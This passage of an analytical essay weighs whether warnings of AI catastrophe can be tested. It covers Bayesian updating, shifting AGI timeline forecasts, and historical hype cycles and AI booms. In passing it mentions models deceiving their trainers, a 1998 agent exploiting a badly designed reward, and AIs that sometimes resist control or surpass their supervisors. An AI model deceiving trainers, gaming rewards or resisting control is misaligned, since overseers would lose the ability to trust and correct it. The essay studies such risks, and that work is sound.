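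Popper's definition is asymmetrical. One white raven would refute the claim that no white ravens exist, but no number of black ravens would refute the claim that a white one exists somewhere. Kokotajlo's version works better for claims with probabilities. If one person thinks AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year and another says 2%, each year that passes without it is slight evidence for the lower figure.

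Kokotajlo also complained that the critics had changed their position. For years, he said, most people denied that AGI was coming, while those who warned about it said that it was coming and would kill everyone. As evidence grew that it was coming, many people accepted that part and then called the prediction that it would kill everyone unfalsifiable. He has a point, because MIRI took advanced AI seriously when few others did. But its record on whether AI would become powerful is little evidence about what goals powerful AI will have.

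A claim can also be true even if nobody can safely test it. Hardly anyone doubts that a full nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, because scientists have measured what single bombs do. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that many AI risks are similar, since some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. The reader said that if a person can work out how a model might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a future model will do it. This argument shows that such deception is possible, which is enough to justify research and precautions but not to justify assigning a high probability to catastrophe. A position is most doubtful when it expresses great confidence in a claim that is very hard to check.

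Supporters of MIRI sometimes credit it with predicting that AIs would exploit mistakes in their goals. Another reader of the essay replied that researchers knew about this before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards a target but no penalty for moving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. The experiment is good evidence that AIs exploit badly chosen rewards, but it doesn't favour MIRI's theory over others that predict the same thing.

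Barnett and colleagues are confident that developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, finding faults and fixing them. They expect AIs to spend a long time at an intermediate level of power, like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They point out that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

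That improvement helps users, but Yudkowsky and Soares also expect fixes to work while AI is weak. The two sides disagree about what happens once an AI could win a fight with humanity, so the same events would test both the warning and Barnett and colleagues' confidence, and that confidence could also be proved wrong too late. Their claim about a long intermediate period is easier to check, because people should be able to watch it happen.

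Other sceptical claims are already open to refutation. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, which he had seen economists endorse. Lunt published his forecasts in *My AI Predictions for 2027* because he felt that gloating at Christmas 2027 wouldn't count otherwise. He predicts that by then AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. The date is useful, but these predictions will be hard to score. METR and Tadepalli already disagree about how much AI speeds up its own development, and some people would count the break-in at Hugging Face as particularly scary.

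Bets could make both sides more precise, but bets on catastrophe are hard to design. Someone who wins a bet that AI will kill everyone can't collect, and money may be worth little in a world of extreme abundance. The sceptic therefore has to pay first and get the money back later with interest if nothing happens. In the discussion of the essay, one sceptic calculated what he would need for a bet running from 2026 to 2035. He assumed that shares would return 7.5% a year after inflation, growing 1.92-fold, and that the other person had a 25% chance of defaulting for ordinary reasons, so he needed 2.56 times his money back (1.92/0.75). He put the chance of extinction this century well below 1%, so the terms of such a bet would depend far more on whether he trusted the borrower than on what either of them believed about AI.

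### What evidence should do to a probability

Bayes' rule offers a more useful test than asking whether a single observation could refute the argument. It works most simply with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that transformative AI is near, say within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Then AI makes an advance that is 1.5 times as likely if transformative AI is near as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 0.375, or a probability of 27%. After three such advances, the odds are 0.25 × 1.5³ ≈ 0.84, or a probability of 46%.

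The second calculation is correct only if the advances are independent. An Olympiad gold medal, a high score on FrontierMath and a solution to a famous problem might all result from one improvement in training models on problems with checkable answers. Someone who knew about that improvement would expect all three results whether or not transformative AI was near. In that case, the three advances count as one piece of evidence, and the probability should rise no higher than 27%.

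By the same rule, if an advance would raise the probability, its absence must lower it. The size of the drop depends on how likely the advance had seemed, as the table shows for someone who starts at 20%.

| Chance of the advance if transformative AI is near | Chance if it isn't | Probability after the advance | Probability if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 27% | 19% |
| 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
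| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |

In every row, the advance is 1.5 times as likely if transformative AI is near, so seeing it has the same effect. Not seeing it is strong evidence against near arrival if almost everyone expected the advance, but weak evidence if it would have been a surprise. A forecaster can therefore reasonably make a large revision after a rare breakthrough and only small ones during quiet periods, as long as the small ones add up. In the top row, about seven quiet periods cancel the effect of one breakthrough.

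Kokotajlo and two colleagues applied this rule in April 2026. They counted it as slight evidence that coding would be automated by 2029 that some researchers at AI companies expected to do it. They said that if nobody at the companies expected this, that would be "a pretty good reason" to doubt it. One would expect enthusiasm inside AI companies either way, so its absence would be stronger evidence than its presence.

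### Updating in both directions

Tadepalli accuses believers in rapid progress of breaking this rule. He calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and describes people who posted that METR's report on Anthropic had made them feel physically ill. Mowshowitz collected reactions to the report, including one from Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Such collections overstate how much opinion has moved, because people who read a report and don't change their minds have little to post about.

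Tadepalli thinks people gave too little weight to evidence on the other side, such as the small speed-up implied by OpenAI's survey and Google DeepMind's return as a leading lab. He himself had mistakenly dismissed DeepMind and thought of AI as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project is the best test of the charge, because it publishes its forecasts and promised to revise them in either direction. The table shows its two best-known members' median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasts made up to January 2026 come from the project's list, though Kokotajlo's 2018 forecast is a rough reconstruction from another forecast. The last row subtracts a year and a half, which is how far Kokotajlo and colleagues said their medians had moved.

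| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025, so the charge that they only shorten their timelines is false. They also gave reasons that anyone can examine. Kokotajlo moved his date to 2028 partly because of an argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 after corrections to the project's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

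The order of the revisions is less reassuring. Kokotajlo moved his date earlier four times by the end of 2022, later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and earlier three times during the rest of 2026. Those 11 revisions changed direction only twice. If each had been equally likely to go either way, there would be so few changes only about 5% of the time. He may have reacted too slowly, taking several revisions to account for each piece of news. But the calculation is rough, because a forecaster should expect to move the date slightly later several times in a row while nothing happens, and occasionally much earlier when something does.

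The project's reaction to METR's report does not by itself show bias. Under the project's most aggressive model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance, so a smaller one would have been unsurprising and should have changed the forecast little. A better test is how the forecasters treat evidence published after their November update, such as OpenAI's survey and Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work. If METR's report brought their dates forward by a year and the later evidence has no effect, Tadepalli's charge will look much stronger.

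### Observations that should reduce alarm

Both sides have named observations that would count against some part of the argument, although not all of them set a deadline.

| Observation | Named by | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the AI companies expects to automate coding by 2029 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | before 2029 |
| No company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team | Lifland and colleagues | end of 2027 |
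| AI is still not meaningfully improving itself | Lunt | end of 2027 |
| AI supplies more research labour, but a shortage of compute stops progress from speeding up further | Davidson | none |
| The gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on real work keeps growing | Naam | none |
| AI surpasses people at AI research but stalls in fields where data are scarce | Tadepalli | none |
| Developers keep finding and fixing faults in AIs that can sometimes resist control | Barnett and colleagues | none |

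An observation meant to test the argument needs a deadline, just as a warning does, because otherwise people can always say that it hasn't happened yet. For Naam's test, the deadline could be the end of 2028. He calculates that the 80% horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. If the benchmark trend is a good guide to real work, those ratios should shrink by then. If they have doubled instead, people who base their alarm on benchmarks should be much less confident.

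The claim that time horizons will keep growing can also be given a deadline. METR's best measurement in April 2026 was at least 16 hours. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, that would grow to about 170 hours, roughly a working month, by April 2028. A shorter horizon then would mean that growth had fallen below even the slowest rate people usually quote. This is the most testable premise in the argument, but it will become hard to test unless somebody funds longer tasks than METR now has.

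One missed deadline should reduce alarm without ending it. Suppose the AI Futures Project gives a 60% chance that AI able to replace human researchers arrives in 2027, and a sceptic gives 5%. If 2027 passed without such an AI or a deliberate slowdown, someone who initially trusted both views equally would put 30% on the project's view. That view would face a harder test by mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that AI would finish advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence around then if events moved at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

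Disappointments, like breakthroughs, can share a cause. Three independent disappointments, each 1.5 times as likely if transformative AI is not near, would lower the probability that it is near from 20% to 7%. If one chip shortage caused all three, they would lower it only to 14%.

Most of these observations concern the speed of progress. Only the one from Barnett and colleagues bears directly on harm, and it needs better records than AI companies now publish. Companies could report every serious failure, how capable the model was and how long the failure went unnoticed. Irving fears a sudden change when models surpass their supervisors. That fear would look much weaker if failures became rarer and developers caught them sooner over five years of rapid progress, including in models that had surpassed their supervisors. Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that no AI had yet been strong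 enough to defeat humanity. To answer the charge against them, they would have to name something that could happen before an AI was that strong and would change their minds.

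## Is the alarm a product of hype?

People alarmed by AI and people excited by it look at the same demonstrations and spending, and both conclude that machines will soon do far more. Critics infer that if the excitement is inflated, the alarm is too. They can point out that leading researchers promised human-like machines in the 1950s and 1960s, and that companies invested heavily in a narrower kind of AI in the 1980s. Disappointment followed both times, and the second time it led to an AI winter, a period in which funding and interest collapsed.

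Both booms began with programs that really worked. How much they say about the present depends on why those programs stopped getting better.

### The first predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion as early as 1959, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years.

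These men had watched computers learn to play games, prove theorems and handle simple English within a few years. Many researchers also believed that playing great chess required the core of human thought, so progress at chess looked like progress towards everything else.

In Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources and found that the early optimism was real but that later writers have exaggerated it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% correctly thought it would take more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity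 Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that the survey's respondents were not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys.

Much of the American money came from the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. Congress told the agency to concentrate on projects with a military purpose, and its AI funding fell around 1973.

Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. This is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but people can accept that and still be alarmed without naming one.

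### Machine translation

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating Russian into readable English sentences such as "TNT is prepared from coal." They had chosen simple sentences, but people expected the same methods to work on any text. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA funded machine translation research for about a decade, according to Hutchins (1996).

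ALPAC (1966), a committee that reviewed the results for those agencies, found that no computer had yet translated general scientific text without human help. It printed recent samples from four systems, all less readable than the 1954 sentences. In one test, people who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After eight years, Georgetown's project still needed people to correct its output, and machine translation with correction took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

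The programs failed because, as Bar-Hillel had argued in 1960, they could not determine what the words meant. Victor Yngve of MIT told the committee that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but how soon was "anybody's guess". He was right on both counts, and the technology became good enough for everyday use about half a century later. A funder who dismissed his undated forecast as hype would have been wrong about the technology but right not to expect a practical return for decades.

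The committee recommended continuing the research for its scientific value, but most of the funding disappeared. Nelson (1967) reported that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. The National Science Foundation did not return to the subject until 1985, according to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI, and published his findings in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) with comments by Sutherland and other scientists. He saw respectable progress in automation and in computer models of the brain, but very little in the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. Yet some scientists had written to him in 1972 that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

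Lighthill's main explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program plans by checking every possible sequence of actions, with ten options at each step. It must check 100,000 sequences for a five-step plan and 10 billion for a ten-step plan. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further ahead. Researchers had avoided the problem by working in tiny worlds, such as a table with a few coloured blocks. Their programs succeeded there, and they expected the methods to carry over to larger worlds.

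British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after the Lighthill report. But the Science Research Council's concern about money had influenced the report. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill's supposedly independent survey from the start, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs.

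Historians also disagree about whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the research community grew steadily throughout that decade and that the only real winter came after the 1980s. If so, AI has had only one clear boom and collapse, which is not enough to establish a regular cycle.

### Expert systems

Lighthill had noticed that programs did well when they contained detailed human knowledge of a subject. Expert systems turned this into a business. An engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote down the specialist's knowledge as "if this, then that" rules, and loaded the rules into a program that chained them together to reach conclusions. The best-known system, XCON, began with 480 rules and configured orders for the computer maker DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

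In the 1980s, people saw a trend in expert systems and expected each new set of rules to automate another profession. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Governments also invested after Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three companies in the field, led a successful campaign to persuade Americans that Japan would overtake them unless the US government invested massively. Hype clearly produced this alarm, because the seriousness of the threat depended on how powerful expert systems were.

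The systems proved expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its rules, and few companies could afford that. The programs could not learn, and they failed unpredictably on cases their rules did not cover. Even a program that diagnosed diseases well saved doctors little time, since diagnosis is a small part of their work. Ordinary workstations overtook the special machines that companies had bought to run the software. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving vehicle.

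At a conference in 1984, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that excessive expectations could end in an "AI winter".

### How the present boom compares

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the expert-systems boom with the current one. Both needed specialised hardware and attracted companies that bought the technology before they knew what to do with it. He cites an estimate that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. Fear of Japan also helped to bring in public money during the earlier boom, as fear of China has in this one.

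The present AI boom is far larger than the one in the 1980s. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985, compared with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024, and reports that 78% of organisations use AI for at least one task. These figures are only limited reassurance that the boom will last, because expert systems also saved real money and nearly every large American company had an AI group in the 1980s. If this boom does collapse, its size could make the collapse worse.

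A more important difference is how the technology improves. People had to write every rule of an expert system by hand, so improving one required more specialists, who were scarce, and made it more expensive to maintain. Developers improve language models mainly with more compute, more data and better training methods, and one model can serve thousands of purposes.

The other major difference is measurement. ALPAC had to compare scattered samples, which showed translations getting worse over ten years, while METR's time horizons come from a regular series of tests and have risen steeply. The old mistake is still possible, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, just as the sentences translated in 1954 were simpler than scientific papers. But OpenAI's agents have also improved at the company's own research, whereas machine translation showed no such progress outside its demonstrations.

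### A warning about hype from 2023

O'Shaughnessy (2023) made the modern version of the objection in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He argued that much of the urgency about superintelligence came from extrapolating one recent trend, in which more data and computing power produced better models. He added that machine learning had seen many short-lived trends and that this one was not guaranteed to last.

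He gave several reasons why it might not. Developers could run out of good text, costs would be hard to sustain if investors lost enthusiasm, and OpenAI's remark that it would not train its next model for "some time" suggested that it needed a technical breakthrough. He also thought the current methods had basic flaws, since models invented facts and handled unfamiliar situations badly.

He was partly right about the breakthrough. Developers did need a new method, but they found one within about a year, in the reasoning models of 2024, and it seems to have sped progress up. His doubts about money have not been borne out so far. In 2023 he worried about companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars more on training. The largest technology firms now spend hundreds of billions a year between them on data centres and other capital projects. Investors have kept paying, so his warning about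 what would happen if they stopped remains untested.

Some of his examples are out of date. He wrote that massive investment in self-driving vehicles had yet to pay off, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. He attributed AI's scientific discoveries to scientists who had recast old problems to suit the software. That is no longer true of mathematics, where OpenAI's unreleased model needed only one prompt for most problems, according to Mowshowitz. His complaint about reliability has held up better, since none of the models Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for employees.

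O'Shaughnessy also suggested that policymakers ask whether fear of superintelligence diverts attention from existing harms, whether it justifies costly measures, and whether it shuts people out of the debate. These questions remain useful even though the trend has continued. For example, the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated in 2023 covered only models more powerful than any that existed, so companies committed to little regarding the products they were already selling.

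### Does the hype cycle describe real technologies?

Many people expect disappointment with AI because of the hype cycle, a diagram from the advisory firm Gartner. In it, expectations of a technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Senator places generative AI just short of the peak.

The evidence that technologies follow this path is thin. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) notes that the model became popular with businesses well before scholars took an interest in it. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's charts and found that their predictions had held up "not that well" (Icon Ventures, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*). *Worth Reading* (2020) lists some of his conclusions: many technologies died, others advanced unnoticed,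 and people missed major technologies even as these became mainstream. The critic David Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on the chart in 2006, already past the trough, and had never been shown at the peak.

Gartner says that some innovations drop out of its hype cycle before completing it. A cycle in which technologies can fail early, arrive late or skip stages fits almost any history, so it is a poor basis for predicting that AI will disappoint. The cycle's vertical axis measures expectations, so if AI did enter a trough, people would expect less of it, but its abilities could keep growing.

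### Bubbles and the fall in AI shares

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money. Shares in British railways lost more than half their value after 1845, but by 1850 the country had about 6,000 miles of track, more than twice as much as before the boom. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to recover. Over those 15 years the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half to 84%. Competition and overbuilding had hurt investors by making railways and networks cheap for users.

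A crash does not prove that a technology is important. Investors in expert systems lost money too, and that technology became a minor feature of database software. Senator distinguishes three ways a boom can end: disillusionment, as with expert systems; a slow adjustment to realistic expectations; and "explosion", where the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. CFG finds signs of a bubble in AI, including inflated valuations and companies that use the label for products with little AI in them. It also finds proven abilities and substantial revenue.

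The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is a small test of whether alarm follows the market. The Next Web reported that on 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

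Measured capabilities did not fall with prices. In November the best score on Epoch AI's tests of its own work rose, and METR still found exponential growth in some abilities. But developers had trained those models before prices fell, so a shortage of money could not yet have affected them.

Stated concern did not fall either. Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward in November, and the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures on a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. There were other reasons for concern to rise that month, above all METR's report on Anthropic, so this shows only that alarm responds to something besides share prices. The fall in share prices was also mild. In early December the Nasdaq was only about an eighth below its record, a far smaller drop than in the collapse of 2000 to 2002.

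Anthropic's share price also moved far more in two weeks than its models can have changed. The company went public on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune.

The AI boom of the 1980s came with little talk of human-level AI, let alone alarm about it. Muehlhauser knows of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with the expert systems behind the boom. Yudkowsky was writing about how to make such machines safe in 2001, when AI was out of fashion. Excitement about AI therefore does not explain why the earliest advocates became alarmed. It better explains why so many others joined them after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, although ChatGPT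 was also evidence of what AI could do.

### Who gains from the alarm?

AI companies can profit from frightening talk, because a product that might take over the world sounds like a good investment. O'Shaughnessy describes how OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed licences for future models when he testified to Congress in 2023, and avoided difficult questions about existing ones. Small competitors would also find licences harder to obtain. Independent Australia's *AI giants sound alarm while racing towards superintelligence* criticises the companies for calling for safeguards while they keep racing. Their leaders may not believe the warnings, or each may believe that a less careful rival would win if their own company stopped.

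Safety organisations rely on donations, so they need people to be worried. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, published Muehlhauser's fairly lenient history of early AI hype. Sceptics have interests as well. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded a company that would suffer if governments restricted AI, and researchers who study AI's existing harms compete with alarmed researchers for attention and grants.

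None of this shows who is right. The council that commissioned Lighthill's survey wanted to limit its own spending, but the combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle. Feigenbaum stood to gain from fear of Japan, and Japan's project came to little. Knowing someone's interest helps readers decide how much independent checking their claims need. A company's redacted account of its own progress needs a lot, while anyone can check a published proof, whoever paid for it.

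Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve extra weight. McDermott warned of an AI winter while his own field was well funded, and Coxon quit Anthropic to protest against the AI race. They can still be mistaken, but a desire for funding or a higher share price does not explain what they said.

### Which indicators depend on mood?

Excitement alone can affect some of the evidence for the argument from trend much more than the rest. The table lists the evidence from most to least susceptible.

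| Indicator | How excitement affects it |
|---|---|
| Share prices | Investors pay for what they expect others to pay later |
| Press coverage and web searches | People write and read about what others are discussing |
| Capital spending | Companies borrow and build on expected demand |
| Expert timelines | Forecasters follow the same news as everyone else |
| Revenue | Customers try products they may later drop |
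| Benchmark scores | Very little, though developers can train models for the test |
| Timed tasks | Very little, though the choice of tasks matters |
| Solved problems with computer-checked proofs | Not at all, though companies choose which successes to announce |

Web searches for AI rose tenfold in five years, according to CFG, which is strong evidence of public interest but almost no evidence about the technology itself. Revenue reflects both enthusiasm and usefulness, because customers may first subscribe out of enthusiasm but are less likely to keep renewing for that reason alone.

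If someone ignored everything in the first four rows, the premise that AI keeps passing limits would survive almost intact, because it rests on tests and solved problems. So would the premise that no known barrier guarantees a stop, and the case that powerful AI could do irreversible harm never depended on excitement. The premise that money and compute are growing fast would be weakened the most. The data centres already built would remain, but nobody could assume that lenders would pay for the next ones.

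Excitement also contributes to progress by attracting the money that pays for chips. If investors lost interest, progress would probably slow, which would be good reason to expect transformative AI later. For someone whose estimate of the hazard rate fell from 20% a year to 5%, the expected loss from starting a safety measure that takes five years three years late would fall from 17% of its benefit to 11%. About two thirds of the original case for starting now would remain, and that part doesn't depend on share prices or headlines.
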